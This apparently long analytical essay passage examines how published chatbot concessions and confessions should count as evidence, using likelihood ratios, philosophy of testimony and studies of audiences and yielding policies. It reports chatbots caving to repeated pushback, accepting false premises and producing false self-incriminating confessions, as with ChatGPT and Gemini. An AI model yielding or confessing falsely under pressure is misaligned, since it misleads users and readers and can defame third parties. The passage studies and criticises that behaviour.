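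Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. When models describe themselves, they appear to be describing AI assistants in general. *Don't Ask* (2026) also cites research in which rewording a questionnaire without altering its meaning changed models' ratings of their own welfare.

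Blandfort and Pawar also found that models made their bad behaviour sound rarer when the question was about themselves. Those answers came in reply to neutral questions, so they are little evidence of what a model will write when a user suggests a confession. They therefore give little support to a plaintiff such as Robby Starbuck, who might argue that an admission of wrongdoing is more credible from a model that usually understates its faults. A model that can't predict how often it gives way in a biology quiz is also a weak source on its maker's political motives.

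### The weight of a concession

How far a concession should change a reader's mind depends on two chances: the chance of getting it if the claim is true, and the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Dividing the first by the second gives what statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{concession} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{concession} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

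The reader multiplies the odds on the claim by $L$. Suppose a chatbot concedes a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3, so $L$ is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 75% likely, and one who thought it 10% likely should now think it 25% likely. If the two probabilities are equal, $L$ is 1 and the concession should not change anyone's estimate.

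How much a concession proves depends equally on how likely the chatbot was to agree if the user was right and how likely it was to agree if the user was wrong. People who share concessions tend to consider only the first chance, but some of the experiments measure the second. After 25 turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro had accepted 97% of the false assumptions in SPINE. Since no chance can exceed 1, the ratio of the first chance to the second for a concession obtained that way is at most 1 divided by 0.97, or about 1.03. For GPT-5.6 Terra the limit is about 1.5. After five turns the limits are roughly 2 and 4. These figures hold only for that kind of claim and for users who are that persistent.

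The same calculation applies to confessions. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on up to 20% of Cooney and colleagues' questions about a bad habit. At that 20% rate, a confession can't have a likelihood ratio above 5.

False claims about easily checked facts succeeded only 1.3% of the time, so the limit for those facts is about 77. A concession there could be strong evidence, but anyone could look up the fact.

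The disagreement that precedes a concession is also evidence. Suppose a chatbot's first answers to questions with only two possible answers are right 80% of the time. It will initially dispute a user's claim with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of one quarter. Multiplying this by the ratio of 3 for the later concession gives 0.75 for the whole exchange. Someone who reads both messages should therefore be slightly less inclined to believe the claim than before the conversation.

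In the letters used for pushback, the ratio for the whole exchange is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,c}{a\,k},$$

and this exceeds 1 exactly when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. It is the same threshold as before. On a two-answer question, a chatbot that first disagrees and then gives in has supported the user's claim, all told, only if pushback makes that chatbot more accurate. Cropping out the first answer removes the part of the exchange that counts against the claim, and leaves the reader to apply the 3 alone.

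### Ten tries, or five hundred people

So far the user has had only one try. Suppose instead that somebody starts ten separate conversations and publishes one in which the chatbot concedes. The reader now has to compare the chances of getting *at least one* concession:

$$L_{10} = \frac{1 - 0.1^{10}}{1 - 0.7^{10}} \approx \frac{1.00}{0.97} \approx 1.03.$$

A reader who began at 50% should move to about 51%. Just two tries cut the ratio from 3 to 1.9, and five cut it to 1.2. Even a complete and genuine conversation then proves almost nothing, because the publisher would very probably have obtained a similar one either way.

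The reader needs to see the failures. With these chances, one refusal to concede has a ratio of one seventh, so it counts against the claim more strongly than a concession counts for it. If the publisher released all ten conversations, nine concessions would favour the claim by about 2,800 to one, while three would count against it by about 30,000 to one. Yet somebody who posts only one success could use the same image in both cases.

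Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. Imagine that 500 people each ask a chatbot once about the same false claim, and that each has a 1% chance of getting a concession. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99.$$

If 500 people press a chatbot to concede a point and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, five will succeed on average. Those five may be sincerely surprised and post what they saw, while the other 495 have nothing worth posting. Even if the chance were only one in 10,000, at least one concession would be 99% likely if about 46,000 people tried, which is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

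Both calculations assume that the tries are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely, but this is often false. Ten people who send identical words to the same model may get much the same reply, so their ten conversations may count as little more than one try. In the extreme case, a "1% chance" could mean that the chatbot always concedes one claim in a hundred and never concedes the other 99. If 500 people then asked about the same claim, the chance that any of them would get a concession would still be 1%.

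The experiments suggest that repeated runs of the same model tend to give the same result. On most of Huang and Zhang's stories, a model's 21 initial answers all agreed with one another. Tang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is, and by turn 25 it had given way on 91% to 93% of the questions at every setting. They report that the wording of its replies varied while the outcome stayed the same.

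The tries can also depend on each other in a way that helps the publisher. After a failure, people usually rephrase, try another model, or copy a prompt that worked for somebody else, which makes the next try more likely to succeed. The chance of eventually getting a concession then rises faster than the formula predicts, so the 1.03 is not a precise estimate. A reader who doesn't know how many tries there were, or how alike they were, can't work out the real figure and has no good reason to assume the 3.

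### When the concession contains a good argument

A reasonable objection to this arithmetic is that a chatbot that concedes often explains why, and the explanation may be good. The campaigner for a car-free high street might get the reply, "You're right, and a survey of till receipts in a similar town found that people who came on foot spent more over a month." The council would be silly to ignore the survey because the campaigner had pestered the chatbot for it.

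The council should look up the survey, which would be equally good evidence if the chatbot had mentioned it and still refused to agree. People can check the argument without knowing whether the chatbot accepted the conclusion.

If a chatbot says "yes" only on the five-hundredth attempt, its agreement is nearly worthless as evidence. A proof or other argument found after that many attempts may need careful checking, because the user has probably kept the most persuasive version, but the 499 failures don't affect whether it is sound.

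The difficult case is a reader who can't check the argument. Most people can't judge a dispute about death rates in Czech records, so they may want to know whether the chatbot found the argument convincing. The likelihood ratio determines how much that verdict counts as evidence.

Models are not especially good at telling an argument from something that looks like one. Huang and Zhang replaced some models' earlier answers with their own texts. Padding that claimed careful thought but contained no argument had much of the effect of a real explanation in keeping a model's answer steady under pressure. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a worked calculation with a deliberate mistake in one step, which could be found by redoing the calculation. When challenged, the model held on to the wrong result more firmly than when it had been given the result alone.

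## What the cases share and why the results pass for testimony

In all six cases, someone presented a chatbot's words to an audience as the chatbot's own statement. The cases otherwise have little in common.

| Case | How the user got the words | What the chatbot stated | Could it have known? | What the audience could see | Whom the words were meant to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders and Claude | Leading questions, then one objection with a reason | Facts about data collection, then an opinion favouring a moratorium | The facts, from public reporting | Both of Claude's answers on the moratorium, but no record of cuts or earlier instructions | American voters |
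| Paul Heaton and ChatGPT | Repeated accusation, false evidence, a drafted statement | A self-report that an OpenAI system had sent texts | No | The final statement and a few quoted replies | Readers who doubt that innocent people confess |
| Grok's apology | A direct instruction | A self-report of regret, and a claim that xAI was reviewing the matter | That it had made the picture, yes; what xAI was doing, no | The whole thread on X, but only the apology in some news reports | Unknown; news readers became the audience |
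| Climate and vaccine disputes | Selected papers, a leading question, choice of judge | Opinions on scientific evidence | Partly, from published research | No prompts for the climate paper; a link to Kirsch's ChatGPT conversation | Followers, legislators and a Stanford professor |
| Burger billboards | Choice of question | An opinion ("most iconic") and a fact ("biggest") | Partly, from public text | The question and the answer | Customers |
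| Starbuck v. Google | Unknown | Self-reports of a user count and a deliberate bias | Almost certainly not | The replies without the prompts | A judge, and perhaps a jury |

At least in the cases where the prompts are known, the person who wanted the statement also controlled much of the text that produced it. Only Heaton is known to have applied sustained pressure.

The parties did not disclose more when more was at stake. The burger chains printed their questions for a joke, while Starbuck's lawyers printed none of the prompts behind the admissions they rely on in court. Heaton and Starbuck also published similar chatbot admissions about faults in a company's systems, but Heaton told readers that his was false, whereas Starbuck wants a court to believe his.

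The difference between an opinion and a self-report matters most. A self-report is more dramatic but usually weaker evidence. Claude supported its opinion with a reason, that a moratorium would give lawmakers leverage, and anyone who follows politics can weigh that reason regardless of who offered it. Gemini's claim that Google had engineered a political bias came with no reason to weigh, so its value depends entirely on whether Gemini was in a position to know, as with a witness who says "I saw him do it".

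*Pseudo-testimony* is text that people treat as a witness's testimony although it doesn't meet the conditions that make such testimony valuable. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are.

### What gives a witness's word its value

In philosophy, testimony covers everything people learn from what others tell them, in or out of court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute over when a hearer may believe testimony. Reductionists say the hearer needs independent reasons to think the speaker reliable, such as a friend's good record of reporting sports results. Non-reductionists say a hearer may believe even a stranger who gives directions to a hotel, unless there is a *defeater*, which is a sign that the stranger is wrong or unreliable.

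Both camps would reject a concession if they knew that the user had dictated it or lied to get it, because that knowledge is a defeater. They disagree about the reader of a cropped screenshot, who has no warning sign and no particular reason to trust it. This reader's position resembles an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which somebody sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it on that basis seems foolish. A chatbot's account of its own workings is similar for anyone who doesn't know how it was produced, because the English is fluent but the reader can't tell how it relates to the facts.

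Reliabilists care less about the hearer's reasons than about how often the process produces truth. On their view, the same chatbot can be a good source on one subject and a useless one on another. This fits the measurements, in which models almost never endorsed a false claim about an easily checked fact but could barely predict their own behaviour. Some reliabilists also consider how well the hearer notices signs of unreliability, but that skill is little help if somebody cropped those signs out.

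Other philosophers think reliability leaves out what is special about being told something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that speakers give hearers a reason to believe by freely taking responsibility for the truth of what they say. An assurance has to be given deliberately, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it.

Very little of this happened when ChatGPT accepted the statement that Heaton had drafted. ChatGPT had nothing to lose if the words were false.

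Lackey's main objection to this *assurance view* concerns eavesdroppers. Suppose a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend assured only you, yet Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some defenders respond by also requiring the speaker to be reliable. Lackey replies that it is then unclear what the assurance adds.

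Everyone who reads a published concession is in Evelyn's position. Even if Claude could give Sanders an assurance, it gave none to the people watching on YouTube, who still have to ask how reliable the answer is. Whoever posted the answer did give them an assurance, and can answer for how it was captioned and cropped.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

A chatbot can give its word only if it can make assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the idea that it can make them. Developers tune chatbots to produce true and informative sentences, and people use them because the sentences are informative often enough. People also recognise different modes in the output. They complain when a chatbot invents a court case in a legal answer but not in a short story, which suggests that the legal answer presented the case as fact. And a chatbot will usually defend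 a statement, explain it, and withdraw it if somebody shows that it is unsupported, as people do with their assertions.

Capitulation weakens that last point. A responsible speaker withdraws a refuted claim, but a system that also withdraws claims nobody has refuted is only partly following that rule.

Williams and Bayne review the objections that chatbots don't understand their sentences, have no beliefs or intentions, can't properly keep track of what a listener thinks, and stand outside the norms that govern assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the objection about norms, arguing that something can assert only if others can *sanction* it. People can notice that a chatbot is unreliable, and training can change it in response, but losing credibility isn't bad for the chatbot. In a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer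 that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism without being punished.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, Grok's apology had no literal meaning, so it was neither sincere nor insincere.

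Attempts at compromise don't fit the cases very neatly. One treats the chatbot as a proxy that speaks on someone else's behalf, like a child whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. Several newsrooms in effect treated Grok as a proxy for xAI, although the request had come from a stranger on X. Williams and Bayne make the general point that in ordinary chatbot conversations there is no obvious person on whose behalf the chatbot speaks.

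Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a different compromise, that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. This fits the request for an apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, but it fits Starbuck's lawsuit much less well, since his lawyers presumably don't think they are pretending. Williams and Bayne object that, under this theory, chatbots and pocket calculators differ only in how well they serve the game.

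They prefer to call chatbots *proto-asserters*, comparable to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and lacks others, but her parents can still learn where she went. If they ask her five times whether another child pushed her and she says "yes" only the fifth time, they should give that answer very little weight because of the pressure, even though her abilities as a speaker haven't changed.

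Knowing whether a chatbot can make assertions would not settle whether to believe it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that present models can assert, because they aren't cooperative speakers. But it also considers the reply that the attitudes behind an assertion may make no difference to how hearers gain knowledge from it. For example, passengers can rely on a computer's announcement of a gate change if the computer gets its information from the airport's schedule, whether or not the announcement counts as an assertion.

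Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a self-report as evidence of what it reports. The statement must be about the system that produced it, and the state it describes must be among its causes. For example, a person's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain only because the rain helped cause the remark. Grok's post that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" fails the first condition, because "we" could only mean xAI's staff. The user count Gemini gave seems to fail the second, because there is no known connection between it and Google's records.

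Šekrst tested the conditions on models small enough to trace through their training. When asked to write its own diary, one of them described a typical human day. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues that people chose for later training. A trained denial is therefore no better evidence than a trained admission. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for Gemini or Claude, but they do show that a model's fluent statements about itself can come from people's choice of training examples.

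One objection is that people are inconsistent when they rely on chatbots' statements about medicine or history but dismiss the same chatbots' statements about themselves. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) says that anyone who does this owes a principled reason, and that self-reports deserve the same procedures as other testimony, though not necessarily much belief. Those procedures supply a reason, because they include asking how the speaker could know. By that standard, it is consistent to accept much of what Claude told Sanders about data collection and reject what Gemini wrote about the motives of Google's executives.

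### Extracted words and extra credit

*False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice* (Lackey, 2020) explains how pressure can make people believe a statement *more*. It describes the case of Juan Rivera, a 19-year-old former special education student whom detectives questioned for four days about the rape and murder of a girl. He denied everything until around midnight on the fourth day. The first confession he signed contained so many mistakes that investigators obtained another. DNA tests later excluded him as the source of semen from the scene. Three juries convicted him, and he spent 19 years in prison.

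Lackey argues that such a confession receives a *credibility excess*, meaning that it is believed more than the evidence warrants. A suspect may admit guilt once, under coercion or deception, and then deny it for years, yet courts let the single admission outweigh the denials. In effect, they treat the suspect as a source of knowledge only when police have undermined his or her ability to respond to reasons. Lackey compares this with ancient Athens, where courts generally accepted enslaved people's testimony only if it was given under torture.

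The pattern of belief carries over to chatbots quite well. ChatGPT repeatedly denied Heaton's accusation, but a headline reported only that it had confessed. Gemini's admissions even included a story of suppressed truth, in which it had tried to alert Google and was now exposing the company. A reader who believes such a story will take the chatbot's usual, cautious answers for the company's line and the extracted one for the truth.

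But Lackey's account covers some ways of getting agreement better than others. It concerns coercion, manipulation and deception, so it fits Heaton's lie about the OpenAI employee. It fits Sanders's objection less well, because Sanders gave a reason, and responding to reasons is what Lackey means by exercising agency. Grok followed an instruction. A review of Lackey's book, *Criminal Testimonial Injustice*, discusses a closer human parallel to Grok's apology, the expressions of remorse that the legal system extracts from innocent people at sentencing and parole hearings. A parole board can't learn much from remorse it requires, and the same is true of someone reading an apology that Grok was told to write.

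The moral side of Lackey's theory is harder to apply to chatbots. Lackey argues that extracting a confession and giving it undeserved belief both wrong the person who confessed. If ChatGPT has no agency to subvert, Heaton did not wrong it. The undeserved belief still misleads the audience, and it can harm others, such as a company or a private individual whom the confession accuses.

Believing the denials instead would not correct the mistake. Rivera could describe his own life and speak for himself again once the questioning stopped, but a chatbot's denial, like its concession, comes from its training and the conversation so far. Claude's answers to Masnick read like a recantation of what it had told Sanders, but Masnick had steered Claude at least as much as Sanders had. ChatGPT's denials to Heaton were true, and the reason to believe them is that ChatGPT had no access to his email.

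### Why an admission persuades

People seldom damage themselves with a lie, so an admission seems safer to believe than a boast. American evidence law relies on the same idea. Federal Rule of Evidence 804 lets courts hear a statement from someone who can't testify if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only when they believed it. In criminal cases, the rule also requires corroboration when the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

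That caution is sensible, since the inference sometimes fails even for people. Lackey cites 367 Americans whom DNA evidence had exonerated since 1989, 28% of them in cases involving false confessions. Juries believe false confessions partly because most people can't imagine confessing to something they didn't do.

A confession also changes how people see the rest of the evidence. In one experiment that Lackey describes, 61% of people who had witnessed a staged theft changed their identification after hearing that somebody in the line-up had confessed. In another, only 45% still supported a suspect's alibi after hearing that she had confessed to stealing money. The figure fell to 20% when the experimenter hinted that supporting her might make them look like accomplices. Gemini's "engineered bias" could similarly make each ordinary error about Starbuck look like part of a plan.

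An admission against interest is informative only if the speaker knows the facts and stands to lose by revealing them. Gemini loses nothing if Google pays Starbuck. Google does have an interest, and it presumably trains Gemini not to defame it, but a leading prompt can overcome that training even when the accusation is false. An accusation that Gemini makes despite its training is therefore not necessarily true.

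A reluctant witness is persuasive for a related reason. When a mother testifies against her son after first refusing, the jury knows that she still loves him and has strong reasons to keep quiet. The truth, or her conscience about it, is a good explanation for why she changed her mind. Because she is reluctant to speak against him, what she does say is mostly what she believes.

The same model generates a chatbot's refusal and its later agreement, and the main difference between the two is the text the user has added in between. If that text contains a good reason, the reason deserves the credit. If it contains only insistence, then insistence was enough to change the answer, and the earlier refusal doesn't make the later agreement any more trustworthy.

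A chatbot that gives in under pressure can sound like a person admitting the truth. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), language models inherit the "artifacts" of human testimony without a testifier's standing. Fiction, trial reports and interviews are full of people who deny something, hesitate and finally admit it. A model trained on such texts can reproduce that sequence, including the line "I was being naive", whether or not there is anything to admit.

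### What audiences do with a chatbot's agreement

The experiment closest to a published concession used a chatbot that researchers had scripted to object and then give in. For *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people in Japan to talk with a chatbot that urged them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, another chatbot called Yuu took part as a fellow listener and raised doubts. In two of those three, the software switched Yuu's instructions from objecting to agreeing at the third turn. The same model, GPT-4.1, generated both chatbots' lines.

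In ratings they gave afterwards, people's own acceptance rose sharply at the turn when Yuu gave in. People who first chatted with Yuu and then saw it give in shifted their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who chatted with a Yuu that held out.

But the conversion may mostly have undone the negative effect of Yuu's own earlier doubts. Neither group that saw Yuu convert changed significantly more than the control group, which had no Yuu. Subtracting the reported differences puts the group with the friendly chat about 0.27 points ahead of the control group and the group without it about 0.16 points behind. Participants had also practised judging whether a chatbot had accepted persuasion, which must have drawn their attention to the moment Yuu gave in. And healthy eating is easy to support, so the experiment provides little evidence about contested claims.

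More research exists on chatbots as fact-checkers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed them with a left- or right-leaning chatbot, and rated them again. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the chatbot confirmed it, and fell by about one point when the chatbot called it false. When the chatbot called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other.

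Partisanship made little difference to these shifts. A chatbot that people saw as politically distant was somewhat less effective at raising their trust in true headlines that favoured the other side, but this pattern appeared in only one of the two experiments and not for false headlines. Given a choice of chatbot, though, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

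On X, the name of the chatbot seems to matter. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, their reactions to Grok split along party lines, while their reactions to Perplexity did not.

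He and colleagues used unfamiliar chatbots and signalled their politics through lists of news outlets, whereas many Americans already associate Grok with Elon Musk. That association could explain why partisanship mattered so much more for Grok. It would also give a publisher a reason to choose carefully which chatbot to cite. The word "even" in Kirsch's phrase "even Grok admits" presented Grok as an unwilling witness. It is unclear whether this works better than citing a friendly chatbot.

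Grok's verdicts deserve some weight, but less than its confident tone suggests. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a comparison on 188 posts in which the gap was smaller, 57.9% against 59.3%. It also reports that some people tag the bot to mock a poster, not to ask a real question, and that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences. But a screenshot posted by someone with a large following can reach far more people than the original reply.

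None of this shows that people believe a claim *because* an AI agrees with it. The chatbots in these experiments usually gave explanations and sources, which may be the main reason people were persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports this explanation. Talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label identifying it as AI and by 13.1 points with one, although nearly everyone remembered the label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect. This suggests that telling readers of a published concession that an AI wrote it is less useful than telling them that a user told the AI to write it.

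Some evidence suggests that the source matters too. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning labels attributed to AI worked better than labels from other sources among people who distrusted news organisations. In a 2025 experiment, 1,450 Republicans saw fact-checks of statements by President Trump, and the LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) argues that AI checks may work best on that audience. However, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that ChatGPT's checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but, according to He and colleagues, recognised only 15% of the true ones as true.

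No published experiment appears to have shown people a chatbot's concession and measured what they then believe. A simple experiment would give everyone the same claim and vary what accompanies it: nothing, the chatbot's final "yes", the "yes" with its earlier refusal, or the full conversation with the user's pushback. If the refusal made the "yes" more convincing, readers would be treating the chatbot as a reluctant witness. If the full conversation removed the effect, most of the persuasion would come from leaving out the pushback. Some participants should see a human expert give the same answers, because anyone who changes sides might be just as convincing.

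## How readily a chatbot should yield

A company could make false concessions rarer by training its chatbot to yield less often, but the same training would affect people who object because the chatbot is wrong. A *yielding policy* is a rule for when a model changes its stated view after a user disagrees. Every chatbot has one, even if nobody wrote it down, because the same trained model answers users who are correcting a mistake, testing it or collecting a quotation.

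### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how much people should change their opinion when someone equally reliable disagrees with them. *Conciliationism* is the view that they should move towards the other person's opinion, often a long way. In David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) proposes a rule. Before working on a question, people should estimate how likely they would be to be right if they and the other person disagreed. If they do disagree, that estimate should become their confidence in their own answer. For two equally reliable people, it is one half.

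Thomas Kelly defended a rival view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), arguing that if one friend has done the sum correctly, the other's mistake is no reason to doubt it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he allowed that the disagreement counts for something but held that the original evidence counts too, so the friend who reasoned well may change their mind less than the one who reasoned badly.

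"Hold firm when you are right" is a hard rule for a chatbot to follow, because it can't reliably detect when it is right. Lee altered the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to make it keep its answers, with a switch controlling when this happened. A switch with access to the answer key raised accuracy by 6.9 points, while switches that estimated whether the answer was right raised it by at most 0.4. This doesn't refute Kelly, who was describing what it is reasonable to believe, but a company needs a rule that its model can apply.

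Elga's rule suits chatbots better than it suits people, because people can only guess how often they would be right in such a dispute. A company could measure this for its chatbot by collecting conversations in which users objected and checking how often the first answer was correct in each subject. The rate would seldom be one half. For example, a chatbot is probably more reliable than its user about the capital of Australia, but less reliable about what the user's landlord said.

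Some objections are absurd enough to dismiss. Christensen considers a friend who says a share of the bill is $450, more than the whole bill, and agrees that nobody need take this seriously. Chatbots haven't always dismissed absurd claims. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) quotes Tianyu Jiang, whose research team got models to accept that the earth is flat, as saying that a model refuses a crazy idea at first but gives up after "a few turns". Jiang's university says companies have made substantial changes since that study.

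Elga's view requires less yielding on moral and political questions. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable on the subject. That may be fair between two people, but it would be awkward to apply to a chatbot, which could then discount every user whose politics differed from those it acquired in training.

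Conciliationism does not justify yielding to a repeated objection. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and an equally reliable user, working independently, disagrees with it. The two judgements cancel out, and the chatbot's answer now has a 50% chance of being right. If the user repeats the objection five times and the chatbot counts each repeat as the judgement of another reliable person, it will put the odds against its own answer at about 1,000 to one, even though it has heard from only one person. This is like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of somebody who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it reported is true. A repeated objection adds evidence only if the user has checked again in the meantime, in which case the user can say what the check found.

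### One rule for everyone who objects

The chatbot usually can't determine whether the user is sincere, let alone reliable. Some people who type "No, that's wrong" have spotted a mistake, and others would have typed it whatever the chatbot answered.

Suppose that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that 80 of every 100 users are sincere, equally reliable, and object only when they have reached a different answer. The other 20 are testing the chatbot or collecting quotations, and they always object. If the chatbot's answer is wrong, 84 of the 100 users will object, 64 of them sincere. If it is right, 36 will object, 16 of them sincere. An objection is therefore 2.3 times as likely when the answer is wrong. It lowers the chance that the chatbot is right from 80% to 63%, which is a good reason to check the answer again.

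Now suppose the chatbot checks, keeps its answer and explains why. After each explanation, half of the remaining sincere users drop the matter, while the other 20 users never do. By the fifth repetition, 22 of the original 100 would still be objecting if the answer were wrong, and between 20 and 21 if it were right. Persistence is now almost useless as evidence about the answer, which is back to a 79% chance of being right. It mainly shows that the user was probably never trying to correct anything. A chatbot that holds out for five rounds and yields on the sixth therefore yields at nearly the worst time.

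The example assumes that sincere users give up equally quickly whether they are right or wrong. A user holding the receipt would presumably persist longer, which would make persistence more informative, but that user can also read out the receipt.

### Four policies, three users

Suppose somebody asks whether shops in a neighbouring town gained when it closed its high street to cars. The chatbot answers that takings fell by 4% in the first year and that results elsewhere are mixed. The figure is out of date, because in May the town corrected it to a 2% rise. A shopkeeper who has read the correction describes it. A student who is testing the chatbot writes only "I don't think that's right." The campaigner who wants the council to close the high street demands, for the fifth time, that the chatbot admit that closures help shops. The replies might look like this:

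| Policy | To the shopkeeper | To the student | To the campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on request | "You're right, takings rose by 2%." | "You're right, takings didn't fall." | "You're right, closures help shops." |
| Yield only to new reasons or evidence | "If the town has corrected the figure, takings rose there." | "The report gives a fall of 4%." | "That isn't a new reason, so my answer is the same." |
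| Give no opinion on contested questions | "Thank you, I gave the old figure." | "The figure comes from the town's report." | "I don't take sides on street closures." |
| Grant the argument and state what has not changed | "With that correction, takings rose by 2% there, though results elsewhere are still mixed." | "The report gives a fall of 4%, though later figures may differ." | "Closures often bring more visitors, but takings still rise in some towns and fall in others." |

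If a chatbot yields on request, people who are right don't have to prove it. The shopkeeper gets her correction accepted at once. But the chatbot would have accepted anything else she said, so she can't tell from its agreement whether she is right, and the campaigner can quote its agreement as an endorsement. Users don't necessarily like it either. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering or agreeable". Yielding on request makes sense where the matter is the user's to decide, such as what colour to paint a kitchen, or where the user wants a text written rather than a judgement.

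A chatbot that yields only to reasons or evidence treats the shopkeeper properly and doesn't reward the campaigner for persisting. But this policy disadvantages people who know something they can't document. An experienced nurse may see that a dose looks wrong without being able to cite a source. People who are bad at arguing will also fail to persuade the chatbot more often than they should, and so will the student in the example, who is right by luck. A chatbot with web search could reduce this problem by treating a bare objection as a request to look again, which might turn up the correction from May.

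The policy also depends on what counts as evidence. Heaton's story about an OpenAI employee was new information, but it was false. A chatbot that can't check such a claim should make its answer conditional on the claim being true, as it does for the shopkeeper, though someone quoting the answer can leave out the condition. Credentials are just as easy to invent. A report by UNESCO and University College London found that 15 models gave up many correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, then tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT yielded, and it stopped correcting him after he claimed to be a scientist. A scientist's word might be a reason to check the data again, but not to accept a claim the data contradict.

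Simply telling a model to follow this policy may not work. When Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and allowed it only a short reply, it abandoned 7.3% of its correct answers instead of 7.9%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Larger models may follow such an instruction better.

A chatbot that gives no opinion on contested questions would have denied Senator Sanders his endorsement, and would deny his opponents one too. But it would also withhold a frank judgement from people who want one and know how much to rely on it. Somebody has to decide which questions are contested, and a determined group can make a settled question look open, which is roughly what the climate paper credited to Grok tried to do. The rule also doesn't cover confessions, because the statements ChatGPT accepted from Heaton and Gemini wrote about Google were claims of fact. People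 can also quote a refusal, with a caption such as "Even the AI won't defend keeping cars" or "Look what it isn't allowed to say".

Under the remaining policy, Claude could have told Sanders, "A moratorium beats doing nothing only if targeted rules can't pass, and I'd still prefer the rules." This concedes as much as his argument supports and keeps the condition and the reservation in the same sentence as the concession. People who crop a screenshot usually cut between sentences, so a "however" in the next sentence would be the first thing removed. A determined editor can still extract "a moratorium beats doing nothing", but only by cutting the sentence in half, which a careful reader may notice in print but a viewer probably won't notice in a video.

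The policy works badly for users who are completely right. If the shopkeeper had disputed only the figure, she would deserve a plain "I was wrong". A chatbot trained always to find some part of its view that hasn't changed would sound grudging and might invent a reservation. The policy should therefore apply only when the chatbot still has one. It also makes replies longer, which doesn't suit a user who has asked for one word.

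A company could combine these rules. Its chatbot could check again after a bare objection, change its answer when given a reason, make its agreement conditional on any claim it can't verify, and state what remains of its earlier view in the same sentence as the concession. It could defer to users on their own affairs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published statement of its intentions for its models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. The most relevant is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that tells a user "you're absolutely right" after hearing an incomplete argument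 is not being truthful about its uncertainty.

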